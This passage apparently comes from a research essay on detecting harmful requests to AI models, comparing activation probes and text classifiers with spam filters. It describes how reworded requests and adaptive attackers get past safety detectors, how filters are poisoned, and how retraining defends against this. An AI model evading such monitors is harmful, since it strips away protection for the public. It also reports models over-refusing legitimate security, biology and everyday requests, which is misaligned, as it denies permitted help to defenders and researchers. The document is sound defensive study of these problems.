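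An activation-based detector can do better than a word-based one on some collections even when their averages are the same. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* compared an activation-based detector with a word-frequency classifier on eleven collections, leaving each out of training in turn, and both averaged 72.8%. The activation-based detector scored 78% to the classifier's 52% on regulatory cases with the written outcome removed, but 55% to the classifier's 87% on a set of legal questions.

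*Structured but Silent* (2026) reports an advantage for activations on a different task, identifying which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 deceptively worded requests, its activation probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers that used short word sequences or sentence embeddings. Together, these results suggest that activations help most when the wording is misleading, as an attacker tries to make it.

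### Reading just before the reply

In Mishra and colleagues' tests, the detectors that caught the most harmful requests read the model's activations just before the reply, where its plan for the reply is visible. There, Latent Guard caught a median of 44% of the reworded harmful requests, while the models' own refusals caught a median of 32% at the same false-alarm rate. Comparing the two within each model gives a smaller median gain of 7 percentage points, and the gain was clear in 12 of the 15 models.

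Out of 100 harmful requests, a typical model refused 32. The detector missed about two of those and flagged about 12 of the 68 that the model answered. Flagging those 12 would be very valuable if the model had given harmful help, but the researchers counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as an answer. In a sample of 135 such replies to harmful requests, only 13 contained harmful help, and most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals in other words. The sample wasn't limited to replies that the detector had flagged, so we can't tell from it exactly how many of the 12 contained harmful help.

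The gain also depended on how closely a detector followed the model's decision. On the reworded requests, every detector with a $\Pi$ of at least 0.25 beat the model's refusals, no detector at 0.18 or below clearly did, and none fell in between. Giving a linear probe more examples labelled for harm made it worse in this position. With 100 examples of each kind, it caught 8 percentage points more than the refusals, and with 2,000 it caught 2.5 points fewer. More labels should improve a detector of harm, so the advantage of the probe trained on 100 examples probably came from tracking the model's decision.

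One harmless request asked for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay. Gemma-3-12B mistakenly refused it, while Llama-3-8B answered it. Latent Guard, reading each model just before its reply, flagged the request for Gemma but not for Llama, matching each model's decision.

Reading the model's internal judgment of harm instead doesn't always avoid the problem. In each of three models that the researchers examined closely, at least 366 of the 750 persuasively worded harmful requests received an answer and got past Latent Guard in both positions, as well as Llama Guard 3. Karne found that rewording a request can lower both a model's internal reading of harm and its tendency to refuse, even when the intent is the same.

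### Recognising a topic without acting on it

A model can represent something internally without acting on it. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) studied political censorship in nine open models. Probes separated politically sensitive questions from comparable ones in all nine, but some models repeated official propaganda, some evaded the questions and some gave factual answers. Removing the political direction from the activations of four models ended their refusals, and three of them then gave mostly accurate or partly accurate answers.

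Another model, Yi-1.5-9B, represented the political topic but never refused questions about it in English. Frank left the model out of the main results because of problems with data quality, so this result is only suggestive. If the same is true of harmful requests, a company's software could act on a signal that doesn't lead the model to refuse, which is what Latent Guard was meant to do.

Frank's experiments also show that high accuracy can mean little. The probes separated the political questions with 100% accuracy, but they did equally well at separating food from technology and even at fitting randomly shuffled labels. Each of the 48 examples had thousands of activations, and a linear probe with that many weights can fit almost any labelling of so few examples.

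Accuracy on new material is a better test. When Frank left one political topic out of the training data and tested the probes on it, they were 94% to 100% accurate at their best layers. When the labels were shuffled, accuracy on examples left out of training fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Frank ranks success on a new topic as only the second of four levels of evidence. The third is showing that altering the signal changes the model's behaviour, and the fourth is studying how the model fails without the signal.

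### Why Anthropic's probe may do better

Anthropic's probe and text classifier made different mistakes and worked better together than either did alone, which would be surprising if the probe only counted words. But Karne found little benefit from combining detectors. At the same false-positive rate, averaging two detectors' scores beat the best single detector for only one of 21 pairs.

Both results can be true because the detectors used different information. Mishra and colleagues' detectors read one token at a time, and only before the reply, in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Karne's probes also read only the request, in models of about the same size. Cunningham and colleagues read every layer at every token, including those in the reply, in Claude Sonnet 4, which is probably a larger model.

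Reading the reply may be the most important difference. Before the reply starts, a detector must infer what the user wants from the request alone. Once the model is writing harmful instructions, their content is in the activations, however innocent the request looked. By then the model has failed to refuse, so a probe that fires is unlikely to be tracking a plan to refuse. In Anthropic's comparison, an attack succeeded only if the reply was harmful and the detector hadn't flagged the exchange, so one detector could outscore another only by catching exchanges in which the model gave harmful help.

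The training data also differed. Anthropic's probe learned from a large collection of synthetic exchanges, while Karne's probes learned from 3,000 prompts and most of Mishra and colleagues' detectors from fewer. The variety of examples may matter more than their number, since Cunningham and colleagues found that using more than about a quarter of their collection didn't help. Model size is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues' probes did very badly on large models.

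Anthropic's comparison doesn't show whether internal state reveals more than the words do, though, because it included no word-frequency or sentence-embedding classifier. Two word-based filters can also make different mistakes, as the naive Bayes and maximum-entropy spam filters did.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

The best test would use cases that nobody can sort by counting words. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* does this by crossing two rules with two situations. For example, one rule might require a company to delete records within 90 days and another to keep them for at least a year, while the company deletes a record after 60 days in one situation and 400 in the other.

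| | Deleted after 60 days | Deleted after 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| Delete within 90 days | Complies | Violates |
| Keep for at least a year | Violates | Complies |

A filter that adds up word weights scores each case as the weight of its rule plus the weight of its situation. The scores of the two violations then add up to the same total as the scores of the two compliant cases, so no choice of weights can rank both violations above both compliant ones. A detector has to relate the rule to the situation. None of the fast detectors in the study did this reliably, whether they read activations or text, but step-by-step reasoning worked. The main model had only about a billion parameters, so a probe on a more capable model might do better.

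For harmful requests, researchers could cross topics with requested actions in the same way, so that neither alone predicts the label. They would train a probe on the same exchanges as several text classifiers, including a word-frequency classifier, one based on sentence embeddings and a fine-tuned language model. The test would use topics and attackers absent from the training data and count only harmful requests that the model actually answered, judged from the full reply. Mishra and colleagues note that overturning their conclusion would require labels of that kind.

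The researchers would then combine the best text classifier's score $t(x)$ with the probe's score $s(x)$:

$$\text{combined score}=u\,t(x)+v\,s(x)$$

They would choose the weights $u$ and $v$ on one set of exchanges, then check on another whether the combination catches more harmful requests than the text classifier alone at the same false-positive rate. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) describes a similar comparison for a model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems. Adding activations to the other predictors raised the ranking score from 70.5% to 77.2%, but with only 135 groups of problems, the 95% interval for the gain ran from just below zero to almost 14 percentage points. A test on harmful requests would need far more cases.

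Researchers should repeat the comparison at the end of the request, just before the reply, and during the reply, in both small and large models. If probes mostly recover what is in the words, adding one to a good text classifier should make little difference anywhere. If the argument from understanding is right, the gain from adding a probe should be largest where the words mislead, and it should grow as models become more capable. Outside researchers can run this experiment on open models, but only the companies that run closed models have those models' activations and the records of attacks on them.

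## How fast each side can adapt

Every detector misses some harmful requests, including detectors that read a model's internal state. How much harm results depends partly on how long a way of disguising requests keeps working after someone finds it, so a detector's accuracy at release is not enough to predict the harm.

### Change that the filter causes

A filter can go out of date even if nobody is trying to evade it, because what it has to recognise changes over time. Researchers call this change concept drift. Fawcett (2003), in *"In Vivo" Spam Filtering*, found that spammers' vocabulary came in bursts. "Lagos" and "beneficiary" became common in one week of 2002 because of a scam that asked for help moving money out of Nigeria. In April 2003, spammers sent many advertisements for playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men. When that campaign ended, few of its words remained useful for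 recognising spam.

The proportion of spam also varied, from 32% to 90% within a month in one person's mail. That changes the log odds of spam, the first term of the naive Bayes formula, from −0.75 to 2.20. The difference is about as large as the weight of "prize" in the made-up filter. A filter that assumes a fixed proportion will be too strict on some days and too lenient on others.

Fawcett treated the contest between spammers and filters as a separate cause of change. Once filters looked for "viagra", spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra" or put invisible formatting code in the middle of words. Some filters then removed the stray characters before checking the message, and counted them as further evidence of spam.

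Dalvi and colleagues designed their game for this second kind of change, which methods for handling ordinary drift leave out. One way to write the difference is

$$P_{t+1}(x\mid\text{spam})=F\big(P_t(x\mid\text{spam}),\,C_t\big)$$

Here $P_t(x\mid\text{spam})$ is how often spammers send message $x$ in month $t$, and $C_t$ is the filter in use that month. With ordinary drift, $C_t$ does not affect later spam, so an engineer can estimate next month's accuracy by testing a new filter on this month's mail. When spammers react to the filter, that test overestimates the filter's accuracy, because installing it changes the mail.

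Dalvi and colleagues also imitated ordinary drift by training filters on one collection of email and testing them on another. The filters did only slightly worse than when they were trained and tested on the same collection. The simulated spammer got every spam message past the ordinary filter. This is one comparison between two small collections, but it suggests that deliberate change does much more damage than drift.

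### How spammers reacted to new rules

SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, relies partly on hand-written rules that its developers update with each release. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran the content rules from six releases, dated 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. For each message, they counted the release with the most matching rules as the best. The January 2007 release was best for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of that from 2007.

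Many tricks nearly disappeared after a rule against them came out. Subject lines in capitals fell from 13% of spam to 1%, and invalid dates from 23% to 4%. Other tricks survived, and illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% of spam to 5% after SpamAssassin began to check for them. The timing suggests that spammers often reacted to the rules but doesn't prove it, since they had other filters to evade and other reasons to change.

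Much spam hardly changed. About a fifth of the spam in 2010 belonged to a familiar type that even the older releases often caught, and nearly half belonged to a type that the 2007 release caught almost every time. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers used old software or still believed that old tricks worked. They also describe Terry Sullivan's earlier analysis of 2,500 messages, from which he concluded that spam changes slowly and that its volatility is a myth.

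Both findings can be true, because the spammers who adapt send a disproportionate share of the spam that gets through. Attackers who adapt probably also account for a disproportionate share of the jailbreaks that get past an AI service's detector. A company that looks only at the attempts its detector catches will mostly see old jailbreaks, and may conclude that attackers aren't adapting.

Old tricks can also come back. The share of spam that the 2007 release detected best rose again in 2010. Guerra and colleagues suggest combining old and new filters so that an update doesn't let old spam through. The equivalent precaution for a probe would be to keep old jailbreaks in its training data.

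### Retraining on the attack

Lowd and Meek tested how well retraining works against good-word attacks by spammers who have already used queries to find effective words. They took 5,000 messages and added words one at a time from a list of 1,000 to each spam until it got past the filter. If 100 words weren't enough, they left the spam as it was. They added the 5,000 messages to the original half-million and retrained the filter, duplicating the new messages to give them more weight. They then attacked a different set of 5,000 messages with words from the same list.

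| Filter | How the spammer chose the words | Change in spam blocked, original filter | Change in spam blocked, retrained filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | First good words found | −62.5% | +0.02% |
| Naive Bayes | Best words found | −87.2% | +1.4% |
| Maximum entropy | First good words found | −99.8% | +0.3% |
| Maximum entropy | Best words found | −99.9% | −0.15% |

The changes are measured against the spam the original filter blocked when nobody was attacking it. Retraining restored nearly all the lost performance, and the retrained filters did at least as well as before on spam without added words. The maximum-entropy filter had been much easier to beat but recovered just as fully, and Lowd and Meek concluded that it depends more on frequent retraining.

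The experiment stops before the spammer can respond, though. Lowd and Meek call the study preliminary and say they "assume (and hope!)" that engineers can retrain a filter faster than spammers can find new words. They also chose how often to duplicate the new messages by looking at test results, which may make the retrained filters look slightly better than they are.

A simple model shows why speed matters. Suppose attackers take $a$ days to find a new disguise, and the defender takes $d$ days from its first use to block it. If the attackers start searching again as soon as the defender has blocked the last one, they have a working disguise for this share of the time:

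$$\frac{d}{a+d}$$

If attackers need three days to find a new disguise and the defender needs seven to block it, a disguise works 70% of the time. If the defender needs only one day, that share falls to 25%. But the defender's time includes noticing the disguise and collecting examples. If those steps take six of the seven days, cutting retraining from a day to an hour lowers the share only from 70% to 67%. Noticing will probably be the slow step for an AI company, because it has no recipients to report misuse as email users report spam.

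A spammer who has a working disguise only a quarter of the time loses about three-quarters of the possible income, but the same gaps hardly inconvenience someone who needs one answer and can wait. Fast retraining therefore hinders people who copy a published jailbreak more than the person who found it.

### When attackers write the training data

Retraining works because a few new examples can change a filter's weights considerably. An attacker who can supply some of those examples can therefore damage the filter. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested this attack, called poisoning, on the SpamBayes filter.

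"Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter" (2008) describes an attack on an organisation that regularly retrains its filter on the mail it receives and correctly labels the attacker's messages as spam. The attacker fills those messages with ordinary words. The filter learns to associate the words with spam and starts to block legitimate mail, so users have to switch it off or search their spam folders for missing messages. With a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 attack messages (about 1%) made the filter useless to most people.

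The made-up filter shows how so few messages can do this. Suppose half of its 10,000 training messages are spam. "Meeting" appears in 50 spams and 500 legitimate messages, which gives it a weight of −2.30. After 101 attack messages that all contain the word, it appears in 151 of 5,101 spams, and its weight shrinks to −1.22. The weights of rarer words change more. A word that appears in 5 spams and 50 legitimate messages also starts at −2.30, but after the attack it appears in 106 spams and its weight is +0.73. Because the attacker can include a whole dictionary in each message, the weights of thousands of innocent words change at once.

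The attack messages were so long that when they made up 2% of the training messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail. A provider could have looked for unusually long messages, although Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker could adjust to checks on length.

The researchers also tested a narrower attack, in which a company stops a customer from seeing a rival's bid by sending the customer spam that contains words the bid is likely to use. With 100 attack messages and an inbox of 5,000, the filter misclassified the target message 32% of the time when the attacker had guessed half of its words.

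One defence is to train small filters with and without each new message, and discard the message if including it makes the filter worse at recognising legitimate mail. In a small trial, this caught every dictionary-attack message and rejected no ordinary spam. It failed against the narrower attack, because a message aimed at one future email may not visibly change how the filter classifies the mail used for the check.

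People in the industry had already argued about whether poisoning was a real threat. In *Does Bayesian Poisoning Exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) noted that their views matched the products they made. Two companies that sold other kinds of filter claimed that poisoning worked, while the makers of two Bayesian systems denied it. Graham, who made one of the Bayesian systems, argued that spammers can't know which words most strongly mark a particular user's email as legitimate. That argument is weaker when one filter serves a whole organisation.

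Graham-Cumming, who had developed a Bayesian filter, tried a different form of poisoning. He sent a filter 341,700 spams that each contained one random eight-letter word, to dilute the evidence from real spam words. The share of ordinary spam it caught fell from 99.8% to just under 97%. He concluded that poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable". Nelson and colleagues later needed far fewer messages, which weakens his claim that poisoning is impractical. But both tested the attack themselves, and neither described a working mail service that spammers had ruined this way.

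### Keeping a probe up to date

An AI company is less exposed to poisoning because its users write little of the training data. Confirmed cases of serious misuse are rare, so companies mostly train probes on examples from language models or paid experts. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short harmful requests for Kramár and colleagues' probes, and the harmful multi-turn conversations were synthetic.

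Users wrote some of the harmless examples, which included a random sample of Google's traffic. If many people sent harmful requests in a new disguise, a few might end up in such a sample labeled as harmless, and the probe could learn to accept the disguise. Nelson and colleagues expected this type of poisoning, in which the filter's owner labels the attacker's messages as legitimate, to be more powerful than the type they tested. On a large service, though, a random sample would contain very few such requests, and the company could limit how many came from one account.

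Synthetic examples may not resemble real requests. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting points and chose the version with the lowest error on a separate set of examples. In the final tests, which deliberately used different kinds of text, another version was often much better. A company could therefore retrain quickly and still release the wrong probe if the examples it used to choose between versions didn't resemble what users send.

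Spam engineers had to update their filters' features as well as their examples, because a new trick could use words that the old filter never counted. *A Case-based Technique for Tracking Concept Drift in Spam Filtering* (Delany, 2005) reports that a filter kept up with spammers when its designers regularly added new messages and reselected the features from time to time. A probe's engineer can choose different layers to read, but the activations themselves change only when the company changes the language model.

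An old probe's weights may not fit a new model, because the same position in the list of activations can mean something else there. Closely related models may be an exception, since *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that a probe can carry over between them. A text classifier doesn't have this problem, and Anthropic used the same one for Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

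Training a replacement detector usually takes little work, because the company can reuse its labelled text. Deciding what to detect and producing good examples probably takes much more, as it did when Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifiers.

A new model can also inconvenience attackers, because a disguise fitted closely to the old probe may fail against the new one. But if the company trains the new probe on the old examples, both probes may miss the kinds of request those examples left out. Disguises that exploit those gaps could keep working through many changes of model.

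### Training the model to resist disguises

A company can also respond to jailbreaks by retraining the language model to refuse disguised requests as it does plain ones. In May 2026, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell tested this on five open models that write out their reasoning before they answer (*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*).

Each training example pairs a plainly worded harmful request with a disguised version. The two may have no wording in common, but the software adds the same few tokens after both, to end the user's turn and open the reply. Training adjusts the model until its activations at those tokens match the ones that the original model computed for the plain request. The quantity to minimise is

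$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\lVert h^{\text{new}}_{\ell,t}(\text{disguised})-h^{\text{old}}_{\ell,t}(\text{plain})\big\rVert^2$$

where $\ell$ runs over the layers and $t$ over the shared tokens. A similar term for harmless requests keeps the model's handling of them close to what it was.

The researchers needed only about 100 pairs per model. They then trained an automated attacker from scratch against each retrained model and gave it up to 40 attempts at each harmful request. For comparison, they used the same pairs to train the models' written reasoning and replies instead of their activations. The last column of the table shows how activation training affected scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

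| Model | Attacks that succeeded, original | After training on activations | After training on replies | MMLU score, before and after activation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 83.1%, 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 30% | 80.3%, 75.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 14% | 36% | 60.9%, 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 33% | 57% | 69.6%, 66.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% | 15% | 75.9%, 70.1% |

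These are unusually good results against an attacker that adapts to the defence. They also suggest that a company might need only a modest number of examples to respond to a new family of jailbreaks, although the experiment didn't measure how long responding would take after the first sighting. But the attacker was a small model with a fixed budget, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks might succeed, especially those with direct access to the defended model's internals.

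The method worked less well against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a document that the model has to process. The adaptive attacker still succeeded on 37% to 96% of those examples, depending on the model.

The loss of three to eight points on MMLU is a serious drawback for a company whose customers use the model for other things. A probe avoids that loss, but the two methods could also be combined. If a disguised request produces almost the same activations as a plain one, a probe that reads those activations should detect it more easily. The experiments didn't include a probe, and the company would probably have to train a new one after changing the model.

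### Automation on both sides

Language models can now help design detectors, as in Google DeepMind's automated search for better probes. One run tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half of the gap in test error between the starting design and the best result the researchers considered possible. The final design performed about as well as the best probe they had developed by hand, with each beating the other in about half of repeated statistical comparisons.

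Searching for better designs is worthwhile because design affects error more than luck in training does. In Kramár and colleagues' comparison of typical training runs, the best design had a weighted error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for a linear probe that averages its scores. That reduction in error was about 13 times the usual reduction from choosing the best of 100 runs.

The search still needed a lot of human work. The researchers had to decide how to score the designs, run a small search, find out why the results were worse on other data, correct the scoring and start again. They think much of the large early improvement came from random variation in the scores. The search also improves only what the scoring measures, so it can't be expected to prepare a probe for a disguise missing from the test data.

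Kramár and colleagues also used the same tool for attack, to improve the instructions they gave a language model for writing test jailbreaks. Some early versions scored well only because they crashed the server, and the scoring counted a missing reply as a success. An outsider who automated an attack would face similar problems and have less information for solving them.

On a closed service, the company should have the advantage in information, because it can see the probe's exact score for every test and run as many tests as it can pay for. An outsider sees only whether the service refused, and risks a ban by testing too often. But the outsider has the easier task. They need only one disguise that works, while the company has to check that each new probe still catches the old attacks and doesn't block too many harmless requests.

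A company could run an automated attacker against each new probe before release, add the successful disguises to the training data, and repeat this many times. Dalvi and colleagues simulated a spammer and a filter taking turns in this way, but the real spammers of 2004 adapted in public. An AI company can now run many rounds in private. The automated attacker will find only the kinds of disguise its model can produce, so the company will still have to watch live traffic for others.

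## What false alarms cost and how they limit a detector

If a company lowered its detector's threshold to catch every new jailbreak, the detector would soon block many people with harmless requests. Because harmful requests are rare, even a tiny false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. The number of false alarms that the company and its users will tolerate therefore limits how strict the detector can be.

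### When harm is rare

Suppose that 100 out of a million conversations are harmful and that a detector catches 90 of them. If it also flags 0.05% of the harmless conversations, it raises about 500 false alarms. If it flags 0.38% of them, it raises about 3,800. The table compares these results with those of a mail filter that catches 90% of spam and wrongly blocks 0.05% of legitimate mail, assuming half of all mail is spam.

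| | Mail, 0.05% false positives | Conversations, 0.05% false positives | Conversations, 0.38% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items in a million | 500,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful items caught | 450,000 | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 250 | 500 | 3,800 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 99.9% | 15% | 2.3% |

If $\pi$ is the share of items that are harmful, $r$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ its false-positive rate, then

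$$\text{share of flags that are correct}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

Nearly all of the mail filter's flags are correct because so much of the mail is spam, not because the filter is better at telling good from bad. In the conversations, even the lower false-positive rate produces more than five false alarms for every correct flag. A company that closed an account at the first flag would mostly close innocent people's accounts.

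Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. A detector that never fired would classify about 99.99% of the million conversations correctly, while the one with 500 false alarms would classify about 99.95% correctly. Performance at a loose threshold can also mislead. For example, one detector might catch 95% of harmful requests at a false-positive rate of 5%, but only 40% at a rate of 0.05%. Another might catch 85% at the higher rate and 70% at the lower one. The first looks better in a test with a loose threshold, but a company that can tolerate a false-positive rate of only 0.05% should choose the second.

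### What each error is worth

Write $c_F$ for the cost of blocking something harmless, $c_M$ for the cost of missing something harmful, and $p$ for the probability that a particular item is harmful. Blocking the item has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_F$ and allowing it has an expected cost of $p\,c_M$, so blocking is better when

$$p>\frac{c_F}{c_F+c_M}$$

Graham thought losing a legitimate message was ten times as bad as delivering a spam, which gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%, though he used 90%.

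To set the thresholds for Google DeepMind's probes, Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted error that gave the share of ordinary requests flagged a weight of 50 and the share of attacks missed a weight of 5. When they compared the finished detectors, they also gave a weight of 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions, which weren't among the examples used to set the thresholds.

Google's weights favour catching attacks, even though they treat a percentage point of false alarms as ten times as bad as a percentage point of missed attacks. In the million conversations above, one percentage point of false alarms is about 10,000 harmless conversations, while one percentage point of missed attacks is a single attack. The weights therefore make one missed attack as bad as about 1,000 false alarms. By the rule above, the detector should then fire once the probability of harm reaches 0.1%.

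Even so, it needs about as much evidence as Graham's filter did. If half of all mail is spam, a message has to be ten times as typical of spam as of legitimate mail to reach odds of 10 to 1. A conversation starts at odds of about 1 to 10,000 and has to reach 1 to 1,000, which is also a tenfold increase.

In an earlier version of their work, Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. The table shows the effect on the probe they selected for further study.

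| | Missed attacks weighted 5 | Missed attacks weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged | 11.5% | 1.6% |
| Plain attacks missed | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Attacks using published jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 7.7% |
| Newly rewritten attacks missed | 42.5% | 69.6% |

In a million ordinary conversations that include 100 plain attacks, the lower weight would prevent about 4,900 false alarms and let through about eight more attacks, or roughly 600 false alarms prevented for each additional attack missed. The researchers dropped the lower weight because the miss rates were so high.

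The probe also became much easier to evade, missing 70% of the newly rewritten attacks instead of 42%. Lowd and Meek's spam filters likewise became easier to beat when the false-positive rate fell from 10% to 5%, and the made-up filter shows why. At a threshold of 2.20, a spammer had to add both "agenda" and "regards" to "Free prize tonight", at a cost of 0.8. If the engineer raises the threshold to 3.00 after complaints about lost mail, "regards" alone is enough, at a cost of 0.3. Allowing fewer false alarms therefore lets more undisguised spam through and makes the rest easier to disguise.

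Rewording a text classifier's instructions may not avoid this trade-off. Kramár and colleagues tried eight alternatives to the prompt that told Gemini how to recognise cyberattack requests. Some reduced false alarms and others reduced misses, but none beat the original on both.

### How to read a flag rate

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic mostly used a fixed budget instead of weights, letting a classifier flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. In their trial on live traffic, the system with the probe marked 0.05% of queries for refusal, compared with a published 0.38% for the first generation of classifiers.

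Most of that improvement can't be due to the probe, as Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison of the systems shows.

| System | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|
| First generation, as originally reported | 0.38% |
| First generation, as rebuilt for the comparison | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 0.036% |
| Production system: probe and text classifier | 0.050% |

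The rebuilt first-generation system had no probe, and its refusal rate was already far below the original figure. The production system's refusal rate is about a third lower than the rebuilt system's but about 40% higher than the text-only cascade's. Some of the production system's extra resistance to jailbreaks, if it is real, may therefore come from refusing more often.

The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, so a million queries would lead to 55,000 checks by the classifier but only 500 refusals.

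A flag rate is not a false-positive rate, because it includes the harmful requests that the detector correctly catches:

$$\text{flag rate}=\pi r+(1-\pi)f$$

A flag rate of 0.05% means 500 flags in a million conversations. If 100 of the million conversations are harmful and the detector catches 90, the other 410 flags are false alarms. If 500 are harmful and it catches 450, only 50 flags are false alarms. The flag rate sets an upper limit of about 0.05% on the false-positive rate, but a company has to examine the flagged conversations to find out how far below that limit it is.

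Flag rates also depend on what the company counts. In its June 2026 launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic said that less than 5% of sessions triggered its safeguards. That upper limit is a hundred times the 0.05% figure for queries. Fable 5's safeguards covered more subjects and were deliberately strict, but a session can also contain many requests. If each request has an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a flag, a session of 50 requests has a 4.9% chance of at least one flag.

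The choice of questions affects the refusal rate even more. When the outside company Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, a weaker substitute model answered about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Vals AI, another outside testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

A low average flag rate can hide a serious problem for a small group. Suppose that 1% of users work in a field where the detector flags 5% of their requests, and that it never flags anyone else. If everyone sends the same number of requests, the overall flag rate is only 0.05%, but someone in that field who sends 100 requests a week has about five of them blocked.

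### Defenders and biologists

People who defend computer systems are one such group, because they have to discuss the same techniques as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the three language models tested refused 12.2% of them, counting replies that gave only vague advice as refusals.

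The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making a system more secure and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none of the requests about reading system logs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of all prompts, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%.

Prompts in which students said that they had permission, or that they were on the defending team, were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for prompts without such a statement. The statements themselves probably caused some of the refusals, because the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7% when Campbell and colleagues removed them. Students may also have made such statements mainly when a request already sounded dangerous, which would explain some of the difference.

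These models date from 2024, and the study didn't separate their trained refusals from blocks by a detector. A more recent case suggests that defenders still have the problem. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes a breach in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The company's main cloud-based language model refused to analyse forensic data from the attack, which delayed the company's response. Campbell and colleagues expect refusals to cause more trouble for automated defenders, since a person can rephrase a request but an agent may leave the job undone.

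Biologists' problems with Fable 5 were more predictable, because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. Its August update let through many more everyday questions, such as how to interpret lab results, and gave healthcare workers more help with clinical tasks. Anthropic still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and acknowledges that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. As a safety margin, it also blocks some requests that are very likely harmless.

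Classifiers block legitimate requests for different reasons. A classifier that blocks a question about a blood test has misclassified it. A classifier that blocks a vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus may be applying its rules correctly, because the same answer could help someone make a weapon. Better training can reduce the first kind of refusal, but to reduce the second, the company has to change its rules or find out who is asking.

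### How harmless phrases become triggers

Many false refusals start with the training data. A harmful request usually contains harmless words, and a model that learns to refuse the request may learn to refuse those words too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help making a video in which actors pretend to be satisfied customers. When the model learns to refuse this request, the harmless phrases "can you help me" and "create a video" become trigger phrases.

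The researchers used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from each training request while keeping the harmless parts. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 that rarely refuses anything refused 3.6% of these harmless remnants. They then trained it to minimise

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{refuse harmful}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{answer harmless}}$$

Each $L$ is the penalty for getting that kind of example wrong, and $\alpha$ is the weight on refusing. With $\alpha=1$, the model learned only from refusals and refused 100% of the remnants. With $\alpha=0.2$, it also learned from ordinary harmless requests, but it still refused 71% of the remnants. The model refused 45% of the paraphrases that dropped some of the original details.

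Spam filters pick up triggers in a similar way. The made-up filter learned to treat "free" as a sign of spam, so the word counted against the friend's note about the school fair.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain how refusal spreads from one request to another. Training a model to refuse request $x$ also changes its chance of refusing another request $x'$, roughly in proportion to how similar the two are to the model:

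$$\Delta P(\text{refuse}\mid x')\propto K(x',x)$$

The similarity $K$ between two requests is high when training on either one would change the model's weights in much the same way. It was high between harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill a python process", and it stayed high throughout training. Refusal rates for both kinds of request rose together, until the models were refusing more than 20% of the harmless ones.

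As a repair, Xue and colleagues trained the model to answer harmless requests that closely match the harmful ones. They replaced about 22,000 general examples with 248 matched ones.

| | Before safety training | With general examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School mathematics problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database questions refused | 0.8% | 99% | 5% |
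| Harmless requests that sound harmful refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful requests not refused (SorryBench) | 86% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The model became much more useful, but it failed to refuse almost six times as many of the harmful requests in SorryBench. With reinforcement learning, a different training method, the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse rose from 8% to 25%, while refusals of everyday requests fell only from 7% to 4%. The researchers counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as an answer, so some of these replies may have contained no harmful help.

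Another fix changes the refusals in the training data instead of the requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, removed stock sentences such as "I can't help with that" and kept only the explanation of what was wrong with the request. A Llama model trained this way answered 71% of the harmless but harmful-sounding requests in one test, up from 39%. It also answered 6% of the harmful requests in another test, up from 2%, but no more than before in a third. Its average failure rate on four jailbreak tests barely changed, from 21% to 20%. When the explanations named the specific act, the model answered 80% of the harmless requests.

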